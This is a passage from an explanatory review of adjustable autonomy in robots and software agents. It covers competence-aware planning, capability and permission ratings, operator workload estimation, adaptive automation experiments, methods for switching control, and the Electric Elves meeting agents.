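The third experiment used the car that has to pass an obstacle through the oncoming lane. For safety, the researchers restricted how far the car could generalise. It could apply what it learned on one single-lane road to another, but approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away, for instance, did not change its estimates for any other distance. The car chose the best level in almost 90% of states after fewer than 60 responses, most of them in the first 20 attempts. The policy it settled on used only level 3.

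These results, averaged over ten runs of each experiment, show that the method can learn an operator's preferences from a manageable amount of feedback. But both settings were simulations, and a simulated operator whose responses follow fixed probabilities satisfies assumptions that a real one may not. Basich and colleagues left trials with people for future work. They measured cost and the choice of level, but did not report accidents or near misses.

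### What the operator accepts may not be safe

Basich and colleagues note that their definition of competence describes the human and machine together rather than the machine alone. A system is only as competent as its operator believes it to be, and they warn that an operator who understands it poorly may limit its autonomy. On the empty road, a nervous operator might override a quarter of the crossings. Supervision would then cost 3.5, and the robot would keep asking for approval to cross a road it could cross safely, which wastes time but does little other harm.

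The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an attentive operator would override 30% of crossings on the busy road, all of them hazardous, but a tired operator notices only half of the hazards. The robot then records an override rate of 15% and calculates that supervision costs 2.5, which is less than the 3 it costs to ask, so it switches from asking to supervision. In 15% of its crossings it now faces a hazard and nobody steps in, yet the data make it look more capable than before. The absence of an override may mean that the robot did well or that nobody was watching, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

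Moving to level 3 makes the error harder to correct, because unsupervised actions produce no feedback. Basich and colleagues note that their simulated car stopped receiving information once it acted only at level 3. If its brakes then wore down, or the traffic on its usual road doubled, its feedback model would not change. One remedy is to supervise a random sample of crossings. At the empty road, supervising one crossing in twenty would add only 0.06 to the average cost per crossing.

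Feedback is also a slow way to learn about rare accidents. Suppose an accident counts as 1,000 on the same scale, and a supervisor would prevent every accident. Crossing the empty road alone is then better than supervision only if the chance of an accident is below 0.12%, or about one in 830. The company would need about 2,500 accident-free crossings in similar conditions to be 95% confident of that from crossings alone. The simulated car moved to level 3 after fewer than 60 responses, which is enough to learn that an operator doesn't object but far too few to establish that passing through oncoming traffic is safe.

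A designer could therefore keep a second record alongside the operator's feedback, of outcomes such as how close vehicles came, how hard the robot braked, and whether it reached the other side. The operator's responses would show which levels of autonomy people accept, and the outcomes would show how well the robot performs. The robot should get more autonomy only when both records support it. This takes more work than the original method, because somebody has to define a near miss and fit sensors that can detect one.

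### Rating capability and permission separately

Agents built on language models raise a similar problem. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil propose rating an agent's capability and its permission on separate scales. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs approval. They object that earlier schemes often merge the two, and that the scheme by Feng and colleagues gives no procedure for choosing a level of autonomy.

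| | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when somebody calls it | Carry out one bounded task at a person's request |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Recommend, while people do the acting |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
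| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Decide for itself within policies set beforehand |

An organisation first rates the agent's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permission. An agent at C3 can have A3 at most. The organisation then considers how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse its actions, who would be accountable, and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, it chooses a lower level of permission. If even A1 is too risky, the agent needs a redesign.

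Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that their company uses. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each part rates C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so the whole system rates C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The second agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but may only give advice (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth and a wrongly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

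Reversibility is an important reason the two decisions differ. Zheng and colleagues count the data repairs as reversible, but they also warn that a bad repair could silently introduce errors. An organisation can reverse such an error only after somebody notices it, and by then other people may have used the data.

The proposal's main contribution is a way to change permission without reassessing capability. The data agent could drop from A3 to A2 if conditions worsened and return to A3 later, while its capability rating stayed at C4. In the competence-aware system, an operator who becomes more cautious lowers the measured competence, even if the machine performs as well as before. With separate ratings, the operator's caution would lower only the permission.

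However, the capability ratings are much coarser than the competence-aware system's estimates. They describe what an agent can do, such as planning or using tools, but not how often it succeeds. Of two agents rated C4, one could complete 60% of a set of jobs and the other 99%. The ratings also apply to a whole system, while an autonomy profile can differ between a busy road and a quiet one. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates or comparison with another method, although they say their two cases demonstrate the framework's effectiveness.

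An organisation could combine the two approaches by using the permission rating to set the highest level an agent may reach anywhere and an autonomy profile to set lower limits for particular situations. The data agent's profile might allow it to restart a failed job under supervision but require approval before it overwrites existing records. Feedback and outcomes could then justify changes to the profile, but the organisation would still have to decide on any increase beyond A3.

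## Are the human operator and the task part of context?

An autonomy profile can require the delivery robot to get approval before it crosses a busy road, but the rule works only if someone is free to answer. A control switcher that lowers the robot's autonomy level without checking whether an operator is available may leave nobody in control.

### The case for and against

The operator and the task both qualify as context under the test of relevance, which counts a fact as context if changing it could change the best level of autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a care robot that helps older adults take their medicines. Some people need only a spoken reminder at set times, while someone with dementia may need the robot to move around the house and do much more by itself. The robot's hardware and the home could be identical in both cases.

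There are also good reasons to keep the operator and the task separate from the rest of context. People set the task, so the robot doesn't have to sense it. Measuring the operator's state means pointing sensors at a person, which raises objections that measuring the surroundings does not. Separate inputs also let a company keep its model of the streets when it hires a new operator, and they help an engineer tell whether a robot lost autonomy because it got worse or because the operator got nervous.

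Whether the operator is called "context" matters less than where information about the operator enters the decision. If the planner's states leave out the operator's availability and the robot checks it separately at the kerb, the robot may travel all the way to the busy road before it detects that nobody can help. If the states include availability, the robot can take a quieter route from the start. Including it makes the model larger, because five operators who can each be free, partly free or busy multiply the number of states by 243.

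### How software estimates the operator's state

Workload is the usual reason for moving work between a person and a machine, but it is hard to define concretely, as *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* acknowledges. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) divides it into cognitive, physical, visual, speech and auditory components. An operator who is talking on the radio may have no trouble reading a message on the screen, so software needs to know which component is overloaded. Few existing systems estimate speech workload or run in real time.

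Physiological sensors are one way to estimate an operator's workload. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), people supervised a simulated aircraft while researchers recorded them with body-worn sensors, an eye tracker and a microphone. The workload values treated as true when training the software came from a model of the tasks, not from the participants. Software trained this way may learn how demanding a task should be and miss that an experienced operator finds it easy. The signals are also ambiguous, because pupils widen in dim light and the heart beats faster after climbing stairs.

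A secondary task measures an operator's spare attention. If the operator starts missing its prompts, the main task is probably taking up more of their attention, but they may also have sensibly decided to ignore the prompts. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, add that such measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, and that they give a busy soldier one more job. They suggest using tasks the soldier already has to do as the secondary task. Physiological signals change faster, but at the time nobody had reliably shown that they work in rough field conditions.

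Other systems estimate competence from the amount and quality of the operator's control input. Lewis and co-workers, for example, modelled how experts and novices differ, and gave the robot more autonomy when a less skilled person was driving. But a slow radio link can make a good driver look clumsy, and an operator who isn't moving the joystick may be either content or asleep. A model of skill can also become outdated as novices improve and experts get tired.

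This monitoring reduces operators' privacy. A record of heart rate and gaze that a switcher uses to detect overload could also reveal an illness to an employer or help a manager rank staff. The switcher needs far less detail, so the operator's own computer could reduce the readings to "free" or "busy" and discard the rest. A "busy" button would be even more private, but an operator in difficulty may not think to press it.

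### Deciding when to step in

Research on adaptive automation, in which a system turns automated help on or off to suit the circumstances, has dealt with these measurements for decades. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo list five methods of deciding when to step in:

- **Critical events.** An aircraft turns on all its defences when an attack begins. Designers have to foresee the event, and the method ignores how the crew is coping.
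- **Operator performance.** Help arrives when a person's results fall below a threshold, which may be late.
- **Physiological assessment.** The system responds to signs such as heart rate or pupil size.
- **Operator modelling.** A model predicts when people will struggle. It treats everyone alike, so it helps people who don't need it and misses others who do.
- **Hybrid methods.** These combine two or more of the above.

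The timing of help can matter as much as the help itself. Hilburn and co-workers gave military air traffic controllers software that worked out descent paths for aircraft. The controllers' workload, judged from their pupils and heart rates, was lower when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

In these systems, an overloaded operator is a reason to raise autonomy, while a robot in difficulty is usually a reason to lower it. When both happen together, acting on either one alone is a mistake, because the system would then rely more on a struggling robot or a struggling person. In that case, the delivery robot may do best to wait somewhere safe.

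### An experiment with two unmanned vehicles

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tested whether help works better when it depends on the individual operator's performance. Sixteen young adults each ran twelve simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with one aircraft and one ground vehicle. In each mission they had four jobs:

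- They identified 20 targets seen from the aircraft, with six seconds for each.
- They dealt with seven stops by the ground vehicle, sending it on or around an obstacle.
- They answered radio messages that used their own call sign, ignored the others, and answered questions about the situation.
- They pressed a key whenever an icon on the map moved, which happened eight times.

The last job measured how well they kept track of events. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, people noticed only 13% of such moves when the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing and 35% at other times.

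The researchers compared three conditions. In the manual condition, participants had no help. In the fixed condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon moves. The table gives results for the second half of the mission, except for workload, which participants rated at the end.

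| Measure | Manual | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive help did significantly better than fixed help on every measure here except the questions. Participants noticed more icon moves with adaptive help, an increase the paper gives as 54% in one place and 34% in another. Its averages work out to about 35%.

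The result is hard to explain, because the adaptive and fixed help were almost the same. At the higher workload, every participant fell below the threshold and got the software. At the lower workload, three participants did not get it in their first adaptive mission, and one did not in the second. The software therefore turned on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the fixed condition, and leaving out the exceptions did not change the statistical results. So tailoring the help to the individual can't account for the advantage, which may be due to chance or some unreported difference between the conditions. The experiment is much better evidence that overloaded people benefit from having a task taken away.

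Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, give another reason for caution. They suspected that changing the level of automation might help just by renewing the operator's attention. The level changed with performance in one group and with time in another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the performance-based group had more changes of level, so they recommend a follow-up in which each participant's changes match those of a partner in the other group.

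### What the task contributes

Reinmund and colleagues found several measures of the task in the robotics papers they reviewed. For the delivery robot they might work like this:

- **Progress** compares the delivery with its plan. A robot can be late because it is stuck, or because the customer is slow to open the door.
- **Predicted failure** is the estimated chance that the robot won't finish, which relies on a record of its capability.
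- **Number of vehicles** affects how much help each one can get. An operator with one robot can approve every crossing, but with ten the requests pile up. Ten parked robots still need less attention than two at busy junctions.
- **Complexity** can be a count of the separate actions in a task, as in a system by Mostafa and co-workers. By that count, a footpath with twelve bends is harder than one dash across a main road.
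- **Sensitivity** is a label that designers attach to tasks they want a person to control, such as handing over medicine.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, offer some evidence of how people would vary autonomy by task. They had 52 people play the parts of household robots and their owner in virtual reality, because no real robot yet had the understanding of speech and surroundings that they wanted to study. In each of 13 sessions, one participant played the human, one a vacuum cleaner and two played robots with a single arm. Together they tidied a flat and talked as they worked. The researchers then classified how independently each robot had acted. These are the counts for the robots with arms:

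| Subtask | Acted alone | Asked for information or physical help | Followed another's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put toys away | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Throw out rubbish | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Put dirty dishes in the sink | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Put clean dishes on a high shelf | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Wipe tables | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Toys and rubbish are about equally easy to carry, but players sometimes had to ask whether an object was rubbish. The dishes were physically difficult because the robots could not reach the shelf. Wiping a table took cleaning spray and then a towel, and some players split these steps between two robots, with one leading and the other following.

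The numbers are small, and people acting as robots may ask for help more or less readily than a machine should. The classification also looks loose. According to the paper, only the human could reach the high shelf, yet five of the robots' attempts at that job count as fully independent.

In this study, the task mattered mostly because of its difficulty, which an estimate of capability could already include if the software made a separate estimate for each subtask. That estimate would not cover how much a failure matters. In interviews, some participants wanted less autonomy for robots that handle delicate objects or do things where personal taste counts. A robot might carry a crystal glass and a plastic cup equally well, and its owner could still reasonably insist on approving only the carrying of the glass. In a Markov decision process, difficulty belongs in the probabilities and the stakes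 belong in the costs, so a designer who combines them into a single "task score" loses a useful distinction.

### A planner that includes the operators

In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) include the operators in the planner's model. The original competence-aware system had a single operator, but they consider a small team of remote operators who support a fleet of delivery vehicles and whose abilities and availability vary.

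Their contextual competence-aware system uses two kinds of information about the team. *Local* information covers whether a particular operator is tired, what they can do, and how good their connection to the vehicle is. *Global* information covers the world and the team as a whole, such as the weather, the time of day, who is busy, and how many other vehicles need help. The operator model therefore includes weather, because it can affect the help a person can give.

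Both enter the planner's state, along with the vehicle's situation and its last level of autonomy. If $h$ stands for the local and global information together, the probability of what happens next is

$$P(s', h' \mid s, h, a, l) = \bar T_h(s,a,s') \times T_H(h' \mid h, s, a, l)$$

The first factor is the original system's rule for the outcome of action $a$ at level $l$, except that the chances of approval, refusal and override, and the result of a takeover, now depend on $h$. The second factor predicts how the operators' state will change. The penalty for asking for help also depends on $h$, so the planner can assign a low penalty to interrupting an idle operator and a higher one when the rest of the fleet needs that operator.

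The second factor lets the vehicle plan ahead. If an operator is likely to be free soon, the vehicle can do the easy part of the trip before the difficult part. The vehicle's actions may also change the operators' state. For instance, entering a hazardous area may alert an operator who was attending to another vehicle.

### The icy route

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that can go to either of two destinations, one worth 100 and the other 10. The more valuable one lies beyond ice, with water nearby that the robot must not enter. An expert operator can drive the robot safely on ice, but an apprentice can't, and neither can the robot on its own. On each trip, either an expert or an apprentice is on duty, with equal probability.

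The contextual system takes into account who is on duty. With an apprentice, it chooses the poorer destination. With an expert, it chooses the better one and drives as much of the way as it can before it requests help.

The original system records only "the operator". It learns that the operator gets across ice about half the time, so it always takes the route to the poorer destination. Whether it should depends on the penalty for falling in. Suppose the trip has a single icy stretch, an apprentice always fails there, and falling in carries a penalty of $P$. The average value of trying is then $0.5 \times 100 - 0.5P$, which is below 10 only if $P$ is more than 80. A high penalty is reasonable because the robot must stay out of the water. If we ignore any penalty for using the operator's help, the contextual system averages 55 per trip and the original system 10.

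A third model, by Costen and co-workers, does distinguish between operators, but it first works out how each driver, including the robot, would act alone and then chooses who should drive. The robot would head for the poorer destination if it drove alone, so the expert has to take over early to stop it from turning that way. The robot reaches the better destination but takes up more of the expert's time than necessary.

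### Results in two simulations

In the first simulation, a drone photographed four places until every picture was good enough. Its operator could be available, partly available or busy. A partly available operator could check pictures as usual, but having them take a picture added a penalty because other drones were waiting. A busy operator could not help at all. All the models in this comparison were given the system's true competence at the start.

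| Model | Reward from the mission | Cost to the operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Costen's model | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| Costen's model with operator costs added | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Contextual system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual system had the best total, although it scored lower on the mission itself than the other models in the table. Its lead came from interrupting the operator far less, so the size of that lead depends on the penalty the designers set for using the operator's time. Adding that penalty to Costen's model produced most of the same gain. In a separate test of learning, the contextual system learned to choose the best level in 100% of cases, compared with 78% for the original system.

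The second simulation modeled a delivery vehicle with two remote operators. The local operator had a reliable connection but was often busy when demand was high. The global operator was always available, but their connection could become unstable, and they could take over driving only in easy conditions with a stable connection. The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, between 1% and 19% lower than the original system's, depending on the route.

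Mahmud and colleagues also let both systems learn over 200 trips. When the weather and time of day stayed the same, both eventually chose the best level every time, though the original system took longer. When these conditions varied, the original system's share of best choices fluctuated and fell as low as 70%, while the contextual system still reached 100%. The original system also asked for help about twice as often.

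### When the software misreads the operator

These results assume that the system always knows the operators' true state. Mahmud and colleagues consider this reasonable for a fleet. It is reasonable for some facts, since software can easily check whether an operator is on a call or a connection is unstable, but tiredness and skill are much harder to observe. Costen's original model instead assigns probabilities to the operators' possible states. Mahmud and colleagues leave extending their own system this way to future work.

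The icy route shows what certainty is worth. If the robot believes with probability $q$ that an expert is on duty, it should try the ice only when

$$100q - (1-q)P > 10$$

If the penalty for falling in is 1,000, $q$ has to be above about 92%. A skill model that is right 90% of the time would not be good enough, but a system that treated the model's guess as a fact would still drive onto the ice.

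A system can know the operator's state perfectly and still make mistakes. On the busy road, a tired operator who misses hazards overrides less often than an alert one, so supervision seems to take less effort. A contextual system that learned both operators' override rates accurately, but counted only their effort and not the harm from accidents, would ask the alert operator for approval and rely on the tired one to step in.

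## How does context become a decision to change level?

A control switcher needs a method for choosing a level of autonomy based on facts about the robot, its surroundings and its operator. The simplest method compares one measurement with a cut-off, and the most elaborate calculates the value of every available choice. Two switchers that use different methods can therefore choose different levels from the same facts.

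### Thresholds and fuzzy rules

A threshold rule compares a measurement with a fixed number. The delivery robot might hand control to its operator whenever its position error exceeds 2 metres or its health score falls below 0.7. Software can apply such a rule instantly, and an engineer can easily find out afterwards why the level changed.

The difficulty is that the right number depends on other facts. Suppose a crossing is worth 10 to the delivery company if it succeeds and −90 if it fails, and asking the operator first is worth 7 on average. If the robot's chance of success alone is $p$, it should cross without asking only if

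$$10p - 90(1-p) > 7$$

which requires $p$ to be above 97%. If the operator is busy, so that asking is worth only 2, the cut-off falls to 92%. A robot with a fixed cut-off of 97% would then keep interrupting a busy operator about crossings it should make alone.

A threshold also treats errors of 1.9 and 2.1 metres as completely different. Fuzzy rules avoid this by letting a statement be partly true. An error of 1.25 metres might count as "large" to degree 0.25 and as "small" to degree 0.75, and the traffic might be "heavy" to degree 0.6 and "light" to degree 0.4. The designer could then write three rules:

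- If the error is large, use level 0.
- If the error is small and the traffic is heavy, use level 1.
- If the error is small and the traffic is light, use level 3.

By a common convention, a rule with "and" in it gets the lower of its two degrees. The rules therefore have strengths of 0.25, 0.6 and 0.4, and the software takes a weighted average of their levels:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3}{0.25 + 0.6 + 0.4} = 1.44$$

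This rounds to level 1, so the robot asks for approval.

Fuzzy rules let designers write down an expert's advice in nearly ordinary language, without estimating probabilities. But averaging treats levels of autonomy as quantities, when they are different arrangements. In the unmapped park with no radio signal, one rule gives level 3 because the link is down and another gives level 0 because the place is new. If both rules are equally strong, the average is 1.5, which rounds to level 1 or level 2, and both need an operator whom the robot can't reach. The list of rules also grows quickly, since four facts with three descriptions each make 81 combinations.

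### Policies and risk scores

An explicit policy specifies what a system may or must do in given circumstances. KAoS, a set of software services for managing agents, stores policies in a formal language that software can reason with. An operator could, for example, require all robots to warn people before moving. The policy would automatically cover any robot that joined the team later, and each robot could give the warning in its own way, with a beep or a flashing light.

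Policies suit limits that should always hold, and an auditor can read them. They work less well in cases their writers did not foresee, and two reasonable policies can conflict. If the delivery robot must never block a cycle path and must never move without approval, it will have to break one of these policies when its radio fails on a cycle path. *Kaa* (2005) describes an extension of KAoS for such cases. The extension uses influence diagrams, which chart how decisions and uncertain facts affect the value of an outcome, to work out whether an agent's autonomy should change in a given context. The paper demonstrates this for naval mine clearance.

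Other designs reduce the situation to a risk score. In *Situation reasoning for an adjustable autonomy system*, Lili, Rubo and Hengwen (2012) present a module that detects events, identifies the situation and the task, assesses how well the vehicle can perform, and then estimates the task's current risk. It combines fuzzy logic with a Bayesian network, which links uncertain facts by probabilities and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. They demonstrated the module on simulated unmanned boats during a navigation mission.

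A risk score measures how dangerous a task is, but not whether a person would do it more safely. If a boat has a 5% chance of hitting a buoy when it steers itself and an 8% chance when a distant operator steers it over a slow link, a high risk score doesn't justify handing control to the operator.

### Expected utility

The fifth method is based on that comparison. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The switcher calculates this for every choice and takes the highest. An early example is Horvitz's LookOut, a program that helped people manage their calendars. It could act, do nothing or open a dialogue with the user, depending on how likely they were to have the goal that the action would serve.

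| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One measurement | Compare with a fixed number | Change or no change | The right number varies with the situation |
| Fuzzy rules | Several measurements | Weigh rules by how far they apply | A level, often after averaging | The average of two good levels can be a bad one |
| Policies | Facts about who is acting, and where | Match them against written rules | Permission, ban or duty | Unforeseen cases and conflicts |
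| Risk score | Evidence about hazards and performance | Combine into one estimate of danger | A score that still needs a rule | No comparison with the alternative |
| Expected utility | Probabilities and values of outcomes | Multiply and add for each choice | The choice with the highest total | Wrong probabilities or values |

Designers can combine these methods. The competence-aware planner, for instance, minimises expected cost but only among the levels that a written profile permits.

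### Preventing rapid switching

A switcher can choose sensible levels and still change them too often. Suppose the delivery robot's position error is 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.1 metres in successive seconds. With a single threshold of 2 metres, the robot changes level five times in five seconds, although its condition has hardly changed. The operator gets control for only one second at a time, which is too short to do anything useful.

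Using two separate thresholds prevents the robot from switching repeatedly between levels when the error hovers near one value. The robot might go to manual control when the error rises above 2 metres but return to autonomy only when it falls below 1 metre. If the error then hovers around 2 metres, the robot stays in manual control, because noise of 20 or 30 centimetres can't bring the error below 1 metre. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual noise, but if it is much wider, the operator will still be driving long after the robot has recovered.

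A minimum dwell time limits the rate of switching directly. If the robot must stay at each level for at least 30 seconds, it can't change more than about twice a minute, however much its readings swing. This helps when the swings are large and real, as when a robot passes under a row of trees that repeatedly block its satellite signal. But a robot that changed level five seconds ago must wait another 25 before changing again, even if a new problem arises, so designers should exempt emergency stops.

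Applying a penalty to each change of level has much the same effect as using two thresholds. If the penalty is 1, a switcher that evaluates only the next stretch of road will give the operator control when the operator's driving is worth at least 1 more than the robot's, and return control to the robot when the robot's driving is worth at least 1 more than the operator's. Between those thresholds, it keeps the current level.

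None of these measures stops a cycle in which each change of level removes the reason for making it. For example, an operator might steer the robot out of mud. All the readings then improve, so the robot takes back control and drives into the same mud. A dwell time only slows this cycle. The switcher has to predict how the robot would do at the other level to break the cycle, as the predictive health switcher tries to do.

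### An office assistant that waited too long

Even a well-timed transfer of control fails if the new decision-maker doesn't respond. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this from the Electric Elves, a team of software agents that helped a research group with its daily arrangements. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes what went wrong and how the researchers replaced the original method.

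Each researcher had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation, order lunch and track the user's location. It communicated through office computers, handheld devices and mobile phones. Its hardest and most frequent decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually answer this better than Friday, but constant questions were disruptive, and a slow answer could leave colleagues waiting.

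The first version of Friday learned its rules from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in the future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other chose whether Friday or the user should decide.

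Early tests were promising. But when the second tree assigned a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the other people at the meeting were waiting too. The researchers therefore gave users five minutes to reply, after which Friday decided for itself. With this version running around the clock, they recorded several failures:

- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
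- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give.

The time limit replaced one rigid rule with another. After five minutes Friday had to decide, however bad its decision was likely to be and however much harm a mistake would do. The 50 postponements were a different kind of error, because Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned, but without accounting for the total nuisance or considering one longer delay. Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might have learned to balance all these factors, but only with a very large amount of training data.

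### Transfer-of-control strategies

Their replacement plans several moves ahead. Scerri and colleagues describe each problem with six items, written $\langle A, \alpha, \rho, \asymp, d, E \rangle$. For a meeting, they are:

- $A$, the agent, which is Friday;
- $\alpha$, the joint activity, which is the meeting;
- $\rho$, the agent's role in it, which is to get its user there on time;
- $\asymp$, the coordination constraints, here that everyone attends at the same time;
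- $d$, the decision, which is whether the user will attend at the scheduled time;
- $E$, those who could make the decision, here Friday and the user.

The agent has to find the actions with the highest expected utility for the whole team. It can transfer the decision to anyone in $E$, including itself, and it can change the coordination constraints, for instance by postponing the meeting.

A transfer-of-control strategy is a planned sequence of such actions, which ends as soon as somebody makes the decision. Scerri and colleagues write $A$ for a decision by the agent, $H$ for a transfer to the human and $\mathcal{D}$ for a change in coordination. The strategy $H(5)A$ gives the user five minutes to decide and then returns the decision to the agent. In $H\mathcal{D}HA$, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if it gets no reply, gives the user more time, and then decides for itself.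 The earlier systems had only two strategies, $A$ and $H$.

Planning ahead also helps prevent another form of rapid switching. An agent that reacts to each moment separately might ask the user, take control back, postpone, and ask again. One longer postponement at the start could be less disruptive than this sequence.

### What a strategy is worth

The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to reply, what the delay costs and what changing the arrangements costs. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions, $W(t)$ the cost of having no decision until time $t$, and $P(t)$ the probability density of a reply at time $t$. If the agent asks and takes control back at time $T$, the expected utility is

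$$EU = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t) - W(t)]\,dt \;+\; [Q_A(T) - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The first part covers cases where the person replies in time. In the other cases, the agent decides at time $T$, after the delay has already hurt the team.

For an invented example, suppose an agent's own decision is worth 6 and the person's is worth 10. Waiting costs 0.2 a minute, and after 15 minutes the decision is worthless. Reply times are exponential, which means that a person who hasn't replied yet is always equally likely to do so in the next minute. If the mean reply time is $m$ minutes, the probability of a reply within 15 minutes is $1 - e^{-15/m}$, and the formula simplifies to

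$$EU_{\text{ask and wait}} = (10 - 0.2m)(1 - e^{-15/m})$$

$$EU_{\text{ask, then decide}} = 6 + (4 - 0.2m)(1 - e^{-15/m})$$

The second line applies if the agent decides just before the deadline. The results for a person at a desk, with a mean reply time of 10 minutes, and for the same person out of the office, with a mean of 50, are as follows:

| Strategy | Mean reply 10 minutes | Mean reply 50 minutes |
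|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask, and wait for an answer | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Ask, but decide just before the deadline | 7.6 | 4.4 |

The agent should ask the person when they are at the desk and decide by itself when they are away, because the probability of a reply in time drops from 78% to 26%. Everything else stays the same, including the quality of each party's judgement.

It is easiest to see why the choice reverses by considering one minute at a time. A reply improves the decision by 4, and the chance of getting one in the next minute is roughly $1/m$. At the desk, a minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.4 for a cost of 0.2. Out of the office, it brings only 0.08 for the same cost. The two are equal at a mean reply time of 20 minutes:

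$$m^* = \frac{Q_H - Q_A}{\text{waiting cost per minute}} = \frac{10 - 6}{0.2} = 20$$

In this example, if waiting is worthwhile for the first minute, it stays worthwhile until the deadline, because the chance of a reply and the cost of waiting are the same every minute. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent should eventually take control back if, at some point, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference between the two decisions. If reply times are exponentially distributed and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the person once it has asked. Their calculations for the office use a cost that grows exponentially, since a long delay is much worse than a short one, and with that cost the agent usually needs to take control back.

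### Moving the deadline

The agent can also buy time. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, a coordination change costs a fixed amount, $c$, and moves the agent back along the waiting-cost curve by $v$ minutes. If the agent makes the change at time $\Delta$, the total cost of waiting until a later time $t$ is

$$W(\Delta) + [W(t - v) - W(\Delta - v)] + c$$

Suppose Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start. The next few minutes of indecision then do no more harm than they would have done 15 minutes before the meeting, because nobody is sitting in the room yet. The postponement is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from waiting than it causes.

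Postponing is most useful when the person is neither very quick nor very slow to reply. A quick person will probably have answered already, and a slow one probably won't answer in the extra time. The invented example shows the same pattern, even if the waiting cost stays at 0.2 a minute and the postponement only moves the deadline. If a person with a mean reply time of 10 minutes hasn't replied by the deadline, waiting another 15 minutes is worth about 1.6, so the agent should postpone if postponing costs less than that. With a mean of 50 minutes, waiting longer would lower the expected value even if postponing were free.

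Scerri and colleagues prove that any number of postponements can be optimal, given some combination of reply times, penalties for delay and decision qualities. They also tested random combinations of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with a penalty for delay that rose exponentially. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. When the penalty rose very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When it rose very fast, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance and then act. Longer strategies were most useful at rates in between.

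### How the Markov decision process chooses

Friday's user moves around, so Friday can't stick to one strategy chosen at the start. Scerri and colleagues therefore model the problem as a Markov decision process. Its states record who has control, whether anyone has replied, the time relative to the meeting, the meeting's status, and the user's location, which helps Friday predict when the user will arrive. The model divides time finely, so each meeting has 2,800 states.

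In every state, Friday can ask the user, postpone or cancel the meeting, announce that the user will or won't attend, or wait. Waiting can be best when a meeting is still far off, since users can predict their arrival more accurately nearer the time. The reward has five main parts:

$$\begin{aligned} R = {} & \text{value of the user's answer} + \text{value of the meeting} \\ & - \text{cost of postponing} - \text{cost of keeping others waiting} - \text{cost of asking} \end{aligned}$$

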